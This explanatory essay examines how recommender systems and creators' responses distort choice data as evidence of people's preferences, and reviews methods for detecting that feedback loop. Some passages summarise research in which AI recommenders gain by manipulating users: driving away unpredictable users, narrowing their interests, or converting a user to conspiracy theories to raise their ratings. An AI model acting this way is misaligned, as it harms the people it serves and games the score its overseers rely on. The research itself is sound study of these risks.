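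What people say they want depends less on what is available than their choices do. A listener can ask for a ten-minute song even if nobody has released one for years, though someone who has only ever heard three-minute songs may not think to ask.

People can choose only from what is available, which limits them more in some cases than in others. A Spotify listener who wants a seven-minute song can play one from 1975, but a reader who wants calm coverage of this week's election can't find it in a newspaper archive. The argument should therefore be weaker for music, where old work competes with new, than for news or political posts. In RLHF, people may have only two answers to choose from, and preferring one doesn't show that it is any good.

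The claim that creators shaped people's options to suit an earlier system is the one that needs evidence, and the evidence varies. German YouTubers stretched their videos past ten minutes once they learned what the payment rule offered, and American newspapers changed their online headlines within weeks of an announcement about Facebook's ranking. The best estimate of recommendation's effect on song length is about 3 seconds, and it excludes musicians who altered their work. With chatbots, an earlier version of the model often wrote the answers that people compare, so the options can come from an earlier system without any creator adapting.

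The strength of the conclusion depends on how much recommender systems have changed the options people choose from. If they have shortened songs by only 3 seconds, they have probably done little to distort play counts as evidence of how long people like songs to be.

### A menu of long and short songs

A simple example shows how a change in the menu can look like a change in taste. Suppose a listener favours any long song over any short one by 1.5 to 1. Give each long song a weight of 1.5 and each short song a weight of 1, and let the listener choose by this rule:

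*probability of choosing a song = its weight ÷ total weight of all songs on the menu*

This is the psychologist R. Duncan Luce's choice rule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that AI researchers commonly use a version in which the weight is exp(*βU*), where *U* is how much the person values the option and *β* is how consistently they pick the best one. This version has the same form as the softmax rule in Hron and colleagues' exposure games, with *β* in place of 1/τ.

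With 10 songs of each kind, long songs have a total weight of 15 out of 25 and get 60% of plays. With 5 long songs and 15 short ones, the long songs have 7.5 out of 22.5 and get 33%, even though the listener's taste is the same.

| Menu | Long songs' share of plays | Estimated taste, ignoring the menu | Estimated taste, allowing for the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 long, 10 short | 60% | 1.5 to 1 for long | 1.5 to 1 for long |
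| 9 long, 11 short | 55% | 1.2 to 1 for long | 1.5 to 1 for long |
| 5 long, 15 short | 33% | 2 to 1 for short | 1.5 to 1 for long |

A learner that uses only total plays will infer that the listener has come to prefer short songs. Even replacing one long song with a short one removes about half of the apparent preference for long songs. If the learner also has data on which songs were offered, it can easily correct for this by dividing each group's plays by the number of songs in the group. In the last row, this gives 6.7% of plays per long song and 4.4% per short song, which is again a ratio of 1.5 to 1.

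A platform that records which songs it showed can make this correction, but outsiders often can't, because their data shows what people played and not what they turned down. This applies to a record label that studies the charts and to an AI assistant that learns a user's taste from their listening history.

The correction's main limit is that it provides no information about songs that nobody made. Suppose this listener would love ten-minute songs, but the catalogue has none. The weight on ten-minute songs then doesn't affect any of the listener's choices, so the data fit equally well whether that weight is 0.1 or 10. A model could extrapolate from the difference between three- and four-minute songs, but people who like an extra minute may not like six more.

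Rare songs cause a milder version of the same problem. With 10 songs of each kind, 1,000 plays put the true ratio between about 1.3 and 1.7 with 95% confidence. If only one song in 100 is long, 1,000 plays include only about 15 of that song. The range then widens to between 0.9 and 2.5, so the learner can no longer be sure that the listener prefers long songs.

Counting songs also works only if the remaining long songs are as good as the ones that have gone. If the best writers of long songs switched to short ones, the listener might choose the remaining long songs no more often than short ones. The learner would then infer that the listener has no preference about length, when in fact the quality of the long songs had fallen.

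Finally, the choice rule may be wrong. Some listeners might decide on the length before they look at any songs, and pick a long one 60% of the time regardless of how many of each are on offer. If they choose from 5 long songs and 15 short ones, a learner that applies Luce's rule will estimate that they prefer long songs by 4.5 to 1, when the correct ratio is 1.5 to 1.

### Testing a new system on the old system's catalogue

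The catalogue can also protect an existing recommender from a better rival. Suppose listeners get 1 unit of enjoyment from a short song and 1.5 from a long one, but only half as much from a song they have already heard that week. The catalogue has 5 long songs and 15 short ones. The existing recommender plays every song once a week, which gives listeners 22.5 units.

A new recommender is set to play 15 long songs and 5 short ones. There are only 5 long songs, so it plays each one three times, and listeners get 20 units. The company runs a two-week test, finds that people prefer the old recommender, and keeps it. But if the new one had run long enough for musicians to respond by releasing 10 more long songs, listeners would have had 27.5 units.

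The test correctly measured people's preference for the old recommender, given a catalogue that musicians had made for it. It couldn't measure how people would feel about the catalogue that the new recommender would have led to.

### When people stop wanting what they can't have

So far the listener has kept preferring long songs after most of them disappeared, but real listeners might not. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster described people who stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes out of reach must be sour. Philosophers call preferences that change this way adaptive preferences. Elster asked why anyone should judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants if a lack of options shaped those wants.

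Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the same problem for AI, drawing on related work by Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. People who learn more about their options may change their minds for good reasons, but preferences that merely adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment are no better informed than the ones they replace.

Suppose that after a few years with 5 long songs and 15 short ones, the listener comes to like both kinds equally. Long songs now get 25% of plays, and a learner that allows for the menu will estimate a preference ratio of 1 to 1. That estimate is correct, but the earlier system helped produce that taste. Allowing for the menu prevents mistakes about what people currently like, though it can't show what they would have liked if creators had made something else.

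Elster's argument covers how people respond to a shortage but not how their response affects supply. When creators respond in turn, the shortage can get worse. Before the listener adapted, each long song got 1.5 times as many plays as a short one. Now it gets the same number, so musicians have less reason to write long songs.

### Systems that gain by changing their users

An AI system may also have an incentive to change people's tastes directly. This problem is separate from a change in the options available to them, though the two can occur together.

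*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing its audience so that clicks become easier to predict. For example, it might drive away unpredictable users or narrow the interests of those who stay. Auto-induced distributional shift is any change an algorithm causes in its own input data. Such a shift can be desirable, as when a driver brakes in response to a collision warning and avoids the predicted crash.

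Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if acting on it would improve a system's score but the training method doesn't lead the system to do so. In one of their tests, a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess is zero for both. But guessing more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other easier to predict in the next round. Programs trained in the ordinary way didn't exploit this. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained several programs at once and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best. These programs often did exploit it, although their goal was the same. In a simulated recommender, the outer loop also made users' interests drift sooner, faster and further.

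One remedy was to keep moving each program between separate copies of its environment, so that it never stayed long enough to benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the simulated recommender.

The definition is broad enough to include creators, since new songs are input data too, but the simulated recommender changes only its users. If creators respond to a recommender, its score can also rise because their work has changed. People tend to finish shorter songs more often because they have less time to skip them. If a company judges its recommender by completion rates and musicians cut a minute from their songs, the recommender will seem to have improved, even though its recommendations are no better and nobody's taste has changed.

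Moving programs between environments probably wouldn't prevent this. The method assumes that the copies don't affect each other, but musicians usually release the same recording to everyone, so all the copies would share one catalogue.

### Predicting changes in taste before launch

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose predicting, before a recommender is deployed, how it will change people's tastes. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, then use it to simulate how the same users' preferences would develop under a different recommender. Their choice rule accounts for how common each item is among the options, so it avoids the basic mistake in the song example.

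Judging whether a change in preferences is worrying requires a baseline. The paper uses two, the preferences people started with and those they would develop if the recommendations were random, which it calls natural preference shifts.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users, because nobody can observe real people's preferences directly. These users gradually adopt preferences that they expect the recommender to satisfy, much like Elster's fox. A recommender that maximised long-term engagement pushed them towards one narrow set of tastes. The researchers then trained a second version that also got credit for showing items people would have valued under the two baselines:

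| Recommender | Value under current preferences | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Also gets credit for the baselines | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

With the first recommender, users were highly engaged by items that they would originally have considered worthless. The second did much better by both baselines, as expected, since it was trained to do so, but it lost 30% of engagement. The paper describes this loss as slight, but a company that earns money from engagement probably wouldn't. The researchers designed the simulation to reward manipulating users, so it doesn't show how often real recommenders manipulate them.

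The method doesn't model creators, and this affects its baseline of random recommendations, which still come from the existing catalogue. If an earlier ranking rule has left three short songs for every long one, a random list will be about three-quarters short songs, and people's "natural" preferences may drift towards them. The method would then treat that drift as safe, even though the earlier system caused it.

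### Which version of a person should count?

If an AI system can change what people want, its designers have to decide whether it should satisfy the preferences people had before the change or the ones they have after it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this question. A person's mental state, written θ, determines the reward they assign to each thing the AI does, and the AI's actions can change θ.

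In the paper's example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and rates the first one −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. Over three steps, an AI that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so it does better by converting him than by leaving him alone. The paper argues that recommenders trained to maximise long-term engagement implicitly have this kind of objective.

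Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find problems with all of them:

| Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores any objections they had earlier |
| The person at the start | Can lock in preferences they would have outgrown |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping them do better than that |
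| The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Often leaves the AI little it can do |
| The person now, ignoring the future | Can still reward clickbait |
| One version chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version they could become | Often allows only inaction |

The last objective lets an AI influence someone only if every version of that person would consider the result at least as good as inaction. A maths tutor might pass this test, but no influence on Bob would, because the two versions of him want opposite things.

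The paper's definition of influence has a gap when creators are included. Under this definition, an AI influences someone if their preferences develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing. Suppose a recommender led musicians to stop making long songs, but everyone still wanted them. The recommender would then have had no influence on listeners. The mathematics could still represent the loss, since the catalogue can be part of the world that people evaluate, but the paper focuses on changes in the person.

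"Doing nothing" also becomes ambiguous. It could mean switching off a recommender today, which leaves the catalogue it helped to produce, or never having built it, in which case the catalogue would have been different.

### Are there better targets than preferences?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. People form preferences from deeper values and reasons, and different reasons can lead to the same choice. Someone who plays short songs may love variety, or may just have a short bus ride. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, and that the people affected should agree on those standards. Such an assistant wouldn't assume it knows exactly what someone wants, would give weight to the values behind a request, and would leave room for those values to change. They point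 out that RLHF already works partly this way, because developers often ask raters whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it.

Standards like these would help with the menu problem. An assistant that knows a listener values music that absorbs them can look beyond the songs they have played lately, or tell them that few musicians now release that kind of music. But people also form standards from the examples they know. Raters who have only used long-winded chatbots may think a long-winded answer is a good one. Still, people can dispute a written standard, which they can't do with a set of play counts.

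*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that the target of satisfying the preferences people express doesn't distinguish a system that respects their agency from one that succeeds by shaping what they want. It also doesn't identify a system that succeeds by shaping what is available.

OpenAI has moved some way from treating people's immediate choices as the target. Its Model Spec is a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, the company says that models need to understand human intentions and values as well as follow instructions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from the new version that warns against two opposite mistakes, optimising for "immediate approval" and privately deciding what someone "really" wants. According to the passage, a model should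 consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think, and help them reflect, without treating its own prediction as a decision they have already made.

This target depends less on which songs are available than play counts do. But a model still has to work out what someone wants from evidence, which includes past conversations and stored memories, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). If the assistant remembers only that a user's playlists are full of short songs, it has the same problem as the learner that looks at total plays. Reflection will help the user only if they know, or the assistant tells them, that other kinds of song exist or could exist. The Spec's aim of strengthening people's ability to choose for themselves gives the assistant a reason to mention those other kinds.

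Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. One such case would be a user whose past choices reflect the few options they had. The Spec also describes intended behaviour, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's caution that the models now in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". If OpenAI uses people's ratings to train or test this behaviour, the results will depend on which answers the raters had to compare.

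### Isn't this true of every market?

Radio, vinyl and supermarkets all influenced what people made for them, and businesses have always judged demand from the sales of goods made to sell. Economists who infer preferences from purchases have the same problem as a recommender. The problem therefore predates AI, and recommenders did not corrupt a previously pure measure of taste.

But markets differ in how well supply follows taste. In the earlier example, listeners favour long songs by 1.5 to 1. Suppose the catalogue starts with equal numbers of long and short songs, and each year musicians replace it with one whose mix matches the previous year's plays. If the platform shows every song equally often, the ratio of long to short songs grows by half each year, and after five years 88% of songs are long. If the platform shows each short song twice as often as each long one, the ratio falls by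 a quarter each year, and after five years only 19% are long.

In both markets, each kind of song's share of plays roughly matches its share of the catalogue, so either platform could say that musicians are giving people what they want, but this is false in the second market. The first isn't ideal either, because these listeners would choose a short song 40% of the time if the catalogue had equal numbers of each kind. Real audiences have mixed tastes, which would probably stop either kind of song from disappearing.

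The problem is old, but it is most serious where the ranking's weights differ a lot from the audience's. It also matters that one company often sets the ranking, records how people respond and trains the next version on the results. A supermarket does something similar with its shelves, but it can't rearrange them for each customer.

### What if the adapted work is better?

Creators who adapt to a ranking may give audiences more of what they like. In the songwriter example, the new ranking rule would have improved songs if listeners had cared about openings as much as the platform did. The German YouTubers who made longer videos also moved away from crowded topics, which increased variety. In Schnidman's model, listeners are better off with personalised recommendations, although that result is weak. Adaptation to preference-based targets is therefore not necessarily harmful.

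Listening data alone can't settle whether the shift to shorter songs has made music better or worse. A platform that defends short songs by pointing out that people finish them is relying on choices among songs that its own ranking may have helped to produce. A critic who takes the spread of short songs as proof that music has got worse has no better evidence. Either side would need information that depends less on what is currently on offer, such as the opinions of people who know both short and longer songs well.

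Even if adaptation has been good for audiences, play counts are a poor guide to whether a different recommendation rule would have been even better. In the earlier test of two recommenders, listeners were reasonably happy with the old one, and no one could have told from the data that they could have had 27.5 units instead of 22.5.

### Compared with what?

The hardest objection to answer is that no set of options is neutral. A listener in 1975 chose among songs that suited radio and vinyl, and other commercial pressures shaped earlier songs. It therefore makes little sense to subtract the influence of streaming and call the remainder people's true preferences. The baselines that researchers have tried have the same problem. Random recommendations and platforms with the recommender switched off both draw on the existing catalogue, which commercial pressures have already shaped.

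This means the argument fails if it depends on discovering what people would want if nothing had influenced the options. A more modest version still holds, because comparing two menus doesn't require either to be neutral. Suppose listeners prefer long songs by about 1.5 to 1 whether they choose from songs made for vinyl or songs made for streaming. A developer can be fairly confident that the estimate doesn't depend much on which rules the musicians worked under. If the ratio is 1.5 to 1 with one set and 1 to 1 with the other, the developer has to decide which to use and should be able to explain the choice.

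Two menus are easier to compare when one contains everything on the other and more. People lose nothing by having the larger menu, provided they can still find things, and their choices from it reveal more about what they like. But their choices from either menu can't show how they would respond to a kind of song that nobody has written under any of these rules. To learn that, someone would have to write a few such songs and play them to people.

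## How could this feedback loop be detected?

Platforms usually try out a new ranking with an A/B test, which gives two randomly chosen groups of users different versions of the system and compares their behaviour. This works well for measuring effects on audiences but misses most of the effect on creators, because both groups choose from the same catalogue.

### Why an ordinary test misses it

Suppose a music service gives half of its listeners a new ranking that favours short songs. At first it can only pick shorter songs from the existing catalogue. Over the next year, musicians notice that short songs do better and start writing them. They would cut 12 seconds if every listener had the new ranking, but only half do, so they cut 6. Both groups hear the shorter songs:

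| Average length of songs played | Old ranking | New ranking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 3:30 | 3:30 | 0 seconds |
| First week | 3:30 | 3:20 | 10 seconds |
| A year later | 3:24 | 3:14 | 10 seconds |

The test shows an effect of 10 seconds throughout. But if the service gave everyone the new ranking, the average would eventually fall to 3:08, 22 seconds below where it started. The musicians' response doesn't appear in the result because it affects both groups and cancels out. An analyst who looked only at the old-ranking group would see songs getting shorter even though the ranking hadn't changed, and might conclude that taste had changed.

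Real tests often cover only a few percent of users, which makes creators' response hard to detect. If 1% of listeners had the new ranking, musicians would cut about a tenth of a second.

One solution is to split the catalogue as well as the users. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) did this on a short-video platform with billions of users. For example, 5% of users might see only a random 5% of videos, while another 5% see only a different 5%. For one group, the recommender reserved some slots for new and little-seen videos. Within a week, that group had 119% more videos that passed 100 likes or other positive responses without further help than the other group. The gap kept widening, and Su and colleagues found that this was because creators in that group were making more videos that found an audience. An ordinary A/B test, which splits only the users, would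 have missed this. The paper doesn't examine whether the creators also made different kinds of video.

Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PinEqualizer*, considered this design for the image-sharing site Pinterest and decided against it. Pinterest would have had to divide every type of content across search and recommendations, which would have cost too much. People who can see only part of the catalogue also behave differently and get a worse service, so the company could run fewer tests at once. Another weakness is that creators can copy hits they see on other platforms, so even a perfect division of the catalogue may not contain their response.

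### Too many videos just over ten minutes

Some effects are visible from outside the platform. If a rule rewards works that pass a threshold, creators should produce too many just above it and too few just below. Economists call this bunching. Here is an invented count of a month's uploads under YouTube's old ten-minute rule for ad breaks:

| Video length | Uploads | Expected without the rule | Difference |
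|---|---|---|---|
| 7:00–7:59 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 |
| 8:00–8:59 | 1,000 | 1,100 | −100 |
| 9:00–9:59 | 600 | 1,000 | −400 |
| 10:00–10:59 | 1,600 | 900 | +700 |
| 11:00–11:59 | 800 | 800 | 0 |

There are 700 more videos than expected just past the ten-minute threshold, and 500 fewer just below it. The simplest explanation is that creators stretched 500 videos past the threshold. The other 200 might be videos that nobody would otherwise have made, or ones whose length would have been further from ten minutes, such as a 20-minute video cut in two.

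This method needs only the length and upload date of each video. The researcher counts the videos at each length, fits a smooth curve to the counts well away from ten minutes, and extends it across the gap to estimate what the counts there would have been without the rule. That assumes the counts would have changed smoothly, which may be wrong because people like round numbers and someone might film a ten-minute workout without thinking about ads. Kerkhof's study offers one check, since only creators who ran ads started making more videos just over ten minutes long. Another possible check is YouTube's lowering of the threshold to eight minutes in 2020. If the rule caused the bunching, the bunching should have moved to just over eight minutes.

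Bunching suits payment and eligibility rules, which often have thresholds, but it is much less useful for finding the effects of ranking. If a recommender gives a little more weight to finished plays, every musician has a small reason to shorten their songs, but no reason to stop at any particular length.

### A dated change and a second platform

An event study compares what creators posted before and after a ranking change with a known date. On its own, this comparison also picks up the effects of anything else that happened around that date, such as an election. A better version also checks what the same creators posted on another platform that didn't change its ranking. Shen's study of newspaper headlines takes a similar approach, using the print edition in place of a second platform.

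Suppose 200 publishers post on both Facebook and a rival network. After Facebook changes its ranking, the share of angry posts rises from 20% to 32% on Facebook and from 20% to 26% on the rival. If the news that month would have raised the share by 6 points on both networks anyway, the ranking change caused the other 6 points of the rise on Facebook.

But publishers often reuse posts. Perhaps the news had no effect, and publishers carried half of their change in style over to the rival network. Then the ranking caused all 12 points, and the comparison shows only half of the effect. The same four percentages fit both explanations. Researchers could try to tell them apart by looking separately at publishers that write different posts for each network.

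The method assumes that posts on the two platforms would otherwise have changed in parallel. Researchers can check whether they did so in earlier months, if someone saved the posts before creators edited or deleted them. Timing is another difficulty. Creators may take months to work out what has changed, and Zhang and colleagues point out that platforms often change other parts of the product at the same time. If a recommender's behaviour drifts as it retrains each week, there may be no single date when it changed for researchers to study.

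Music is a poor fit for this method because musicians usually release the same recording everywhere.

### Following the same creators

To separate adaptation from entry and exit, researchers have to track individual creators. Suppose 100 artists each release one song a year. Between the first year and the second, 20 of them stop and 20 newcomers replace them:

| Artists | Number | Average length, year 1 | Average length, year 2 |
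|---|---|---|---|
| Active in both years | 80 | 235 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Stopped after year 1 | 20 | 260 seconds | – |
| Started in year 2 | 20 | – | 200 seconds |
| All active artists | 100 | 240 seconds | 224 seconds |

The average falls by 16 seconds. The 80% of artists who were active in both years cut their songs by 5 seconds, which accounts for 4 seconds of the fall. The other 12 seconds come from replacing the remaining 20%, who made long songs, with artists whose songs are 60 seconds shorter. In this example, three-quarters of the change would have happened even if no artist had shortened their songs.

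The calculation requires a reliable record of who made what, including work that has since disappeared from the platform. Pseudonyms can make that record misleading. For example, the roughly 20 songwriters behind more than 500 artist names on Spotify would look like hundreds of newcomers. Studying only the artists who remain could also overstate how willing musicians are to adapt, if those who refuse to shorten their songs lose their audience and give up.

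Tracking creators can show which of them changed, but not why they did. *Crowdsourcing, Attention and Productivity* (2008) compared how many videos people uploaded after getting more views than usual and after getting fewer. According to the study, attention and later output were correlated, but this doesn't show that attention was the cause. For example, someone with a new camera and a free summer might get more views and also upload more. Srinivasan (2023), in *Paying Attention*, therefore searched two billion Reddit posts for differences in attention that were close to random. According to Munger, in *On Social Media, Demand Slopes Upwards*, three extra comments led people to post 15% more.

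### Giving creators different amounts of exposure

A platform can avoid this problem by choosing at random whose work gets a bigger audience. *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (Lada, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports that Facebook showed the posts of a random 2% of producers to more of their followers. Likes rose by 26% and comments by 9%, but these producers posted only 0.19% more. Most may have barely responded. When the researchers split producers by the feature that best predicted a response, one half posted about 1.5% more and the other half showed no clear change.

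Experiments like this have a problem called interference, because creators compete for the same viewers. If boosted creators make 3% more videos and the others lose views and make 2% fewer, the measured gap is 5%, even though the boost added only 3%. Boosting only 2% of creators reduces this problem, because the lost views are spread across the other 98% and each of them loses few.

In *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*, Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024) measured how misleading the results can be. They tested a new algorithm for promoted videos on Weixin Channels, a Chinese short-video platform. Half of the creators' videos were scored by the new algorithm and half by the old one. The new algorithm gave higher scores, so the videos it scored made up 56% of those shown. A simple comparison would suggest that it gets creators 27% more exposure (56 ÷ 44). But if the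 platform used it for everyone, the average creator would gain nothing, because the number of slots would be the same.

The researchers also divided viewers and creators into separate worlds, and ran the new algorithm in one and the old algorithm in another. On one measure of engagement, the new algorithm appeared significantly better in the simple comparison but was significantly worse in the separate worlds.

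Zhan and colleagues then corrected the simple comparison with a model of how the algorithm chooses among about 15 candidate videos. They used the model to estimate what viewers would have seen if every video had been scored the new way, and if none had. The corrected results were close to those from the separate worlds on all three measures. The correction is useful for handling competition between existing videos, but it leaves out any change in what creators make, because the experiment lasted only eight days and the model takes the available videos as given.

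A social network can also randomise what a creator's contacts see. LinkedIn did this to increase feedback to members who usually got little. *Using Ego-Clusters to Measure Network Effects at LinkedIn* (2019) reports that these members became 0.3% more likely to post something new (p = 0.09), which is weak evidence of a very small effect.

### Changing what gets rewarded

To test whether creators adapt, someone has to reward different things at random.

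*Incentivizing Engagement* (Balbuzanov, Gars and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at a Kenyan news site where freelance writers chose their own topics. The site normally paid about a dollar per article. For five months from September 2017, it kept some randomly chosen writers on that rate and paid others according to how many people viewed their articles. The main comparison covers 146 writers, who didn't know they were in an experiment.

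Among writers paid by the view, the share of political stories rose by 33 percentage points and the share of local reporting fell by 19 points. These writers also used 17% fewer positive words in their headlines. Each article got about three times as many views, but they published 74% fewer articles.

This is strong evidence that rewarding engagement can change what people write, but the fall in output makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose a writer used to publish 100 articles, 30 of them political. After a 74% cut in output and a 33-point rise in the political share, the writer publishes 26 articles, about 16 of them political. Most of the writer's articles are now political, but there are fewer political articles than before. Part of the change may therefore come from writers dropping stories that weren't worth the effort, rather than writing new kinds of story. The experiment also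 ran during a disputed presidential election, when political stories probably had unusually large audiences.

The Kenyan experiment changed how writers were paid rather than how their work was ranked. A platform could test ranking by giving comments extra weight for a random half of creators, then checking whether those creators start making more provocative videos. But the Kenyan writers knew how they would be paid, while video makers would have to work out the new rule from how their videos performed. Video makers would also see and copy hits by creators in the other half, whereas the Kenyan writers didn't know each other and the news site kept the groups in separate WhatsApp chats.

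### Freezing the catalogue

The remaining problem is to distinguish changes in what people like from changes in what is available. A platform could do this by giving some users a fixed catalogue.

Pinterest already runs a similar experiment to measure the value of new content. One group of users sees only content that existed before the experiment began. The company randomly removes the same amount of content from everyone else's catalogue, so that neither group has more to choose from. In 2025, Gudmundsson and colleagues found that access to new content raised the number of shopping sessions by 18.5%, several times the gain for other sessions.

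A music service could adapt the design to study taste. Suppose it gives some listeners a frozen catalogue in random order, gives others the same frozen catalogue with the usual ranking, and leaves everyone else on the normal service. After a year, short songs' share of plays might have changed like this:

| Catalogue | Order | Rise in short songs' share of plays |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Random | 3 points |
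| Frozen | Ranked | 8 points |
| Current | Ranked | 15 points |

Changes in the ranking add about 5 points, and new releases add about 7. Neither can directly explain the 3-point rise, so it probably reflects a change in taste.

This assumes that the listeners' taste develops as it would have on the normal service. But people with the frozen catalogue still hear new songs on the radio, and after a year they may be bored with the old ones. The method would fail within days for news, because few people want to read old news. An average can also hide opposite reactions. When the platform that Hu and colleagues worked with removed half of small creators' videos from some viewers' recommendations, watch time rose by 0.33% overall but fell among the most active viewers.

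### The sleep reminder that kept people up

An experiment can also change the recommender it is supposed to measure. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. The platform asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling people to go to bed. For about a week in spring 2022, it raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 am and 5 am for a random 10% of users, until each user had received one.

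In this group, late-night use rose 14.75% and overall use rose 2.18%. The boost affected at most one of the roughly 400 videos a typical user received each day. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher than in the control group.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they wanted, so it had little data that could correct the mistake. In their view, the reminders produced that data, and the recommender then changed what it showed those users. Afterwards, the users' feeds contained more videos from categories popular with fans of celebrity content, such as games and anime. Time spent watching live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't control, didn't change.

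This explanation is plausible, though the researchers couldn't observe the recommender updating. They also can't rule out that the celebrities made people like the platform more. The effect appeared strongest for people who had previously received a moderate number of celebrity videos, but this evidence is weak because the differences between groups weren't statistically significant.

This result suggests that the other methods could also change the recommender. Random recommendations and frozen catalogues show people things they wouldn't normally see, and the recommender may learn from their reactions. It may then behave differently for those users after the test, and to some extent for everyone, because it pools data across users. Luo and colleagues say that such spillovers would make their own estimates too low. A platform could exclude the test data from training and keep measuring for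 a couple of months after the test to see whether the recommender had changed anyway.

### How far can a platform move its creators?

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a single number for how much a company can change the behaviour of the people who use its platform. Let *z*(*u*) describe what participant *u* does now, and let *z_f*(*u*) describe what they would do if the company took action *f*, such as introducing a new ranking. For *n* participants, performative power is

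*P = max over all actions f of (1/n) × the sum over all u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]*

Here dist measures how different two behaviours are, and E is the expected value. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum.) The participants can be viewers or creators. For creators, *z* might be the length of a song or the topic of a video.

Suppose a new ranking would lead four musicians to change the length of their songs by −30, −10, 0 and +20 seconds. The average song would get only 5 seconds shorter because some of the changes cancel out, so a trend line would miss most of the ranking's influence. The average distance between the old and new lengths, which ignores direction, is (30 + 10 + 0 + 20) ÷ 4 = 15 seconds. If no other action the company could take would have a larger effect, its performative power is 15 seconds.

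Nobody can test every possible action, but because the definition takes the maximum effect, measuring the effect of any one action gives a lower bound on the platform's power. Hardt and colleagues use an earlier study of search advertising as an example. Moving an ad from the second position to the first raised its clicks by 0.0048 per view, or 21%, so the search engine has at least that much power over what people click. A similar bound for creators would be harder to get from an experiment on a few of them, because a new ranking affects everyone at once and creators respond to each other.

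Performative power also indicates how much the menu problem matters. Hardt and colleagues prove that when this power is low, a company that trains its model on past data does almost as well as one that anticipates how people will respond. In their theoretical model, participants adapt to a platform only as far as its advantage over the alternatives makes worthwhile. If two platforms are interchangeable, the power of each can fall to zero. For example, a musician who could find the same audience elsewhere would have little reason to rewrite a song for Spotify.

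High performative power isn't necessarily harmful. A platform that persuaded every video maker to add accurate subtitles would have a lot of it. Hardt and colleagues suggest using it to identify markets to investigate further, and say that showing harm requires further argument.

### What could a platform or auditor track?

A small set of indicators would cover most of the loop:

| Indicator | What it could reveal | Who could measure it | Main weakness |
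|---|---|---|---|
| Extra works just past each threshold | Adaptation to payment rules | Anyone with public data | Misses rules without thresholds |
| Change in new work by the same creators | Adaptation | Anyone with good archives | Doesn't identify the cause |
| Number of creators joining, leaving and finding an audience | Entry and exit | Mostly the platform | Says little about what they make |
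| Choices from a frozen catalogue | Changes in taste | The platform | People also hear new work elsewhere |
| Output when a random group of creators faces a different rule | Effect of the rule itself | The platform | Creators may not notice, or may copy each other |

Some companies already track the number of creators. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) uses the number of creators active each day as its main creator-side measure. Pinterest counts providers whose content gets more than a set share of engagement, and this number rose by 99% in a year. Pinterest credits its new recommendation system, but a year-on-year comparison can't show how much of the rise would have happened without it.

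The indicators are most useful together. If the same musicians are shortening their songs while listeners' choices from a frozen catalogue stay the same, a general shift in taste is an unlikely cause. If most of the change comes from new artists, the platform should look at what has made releasing short songs worthwhile.

Platforms should also keep a dated log of every significant change to their ranking and payment rules. The log would take little effort to keep, and researchers could use it to run event studies years later.

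### What can outside researchers get?

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act lets eligible researchers request some of this data from online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can ask for data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. This would be enough to look for bunching and to follow creators from the time access begins.

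Since 29 October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply through a national regulator for data that isn't public. The regulator checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. They must also disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request. Examples of requestable data in the Commission's detailed rules include data on recommendations, records of what individual users saw, and the results of A/B tests. A platform can ask the regulator to amend the request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets.

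The research must help people understand systemic risks in the EU or judge what platforms do about them. These risks include harm to elections, public debate, media pluralism and children. A study of whether Facebook's ranking makes political parties' posts angrier should qualify, but a study of song length would be much harder to justify. Spotify also wasn't among the designated services when the new access rules took effect.

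Article 40 also gives researchers access to data but no right to make a platform run an experiment. If a platform has never frozen a catalogue for some users or tried different ranking rules on different creators, researchers can't request results from those experiments.

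## Can a recommender system be designed with creators' responses in mind?

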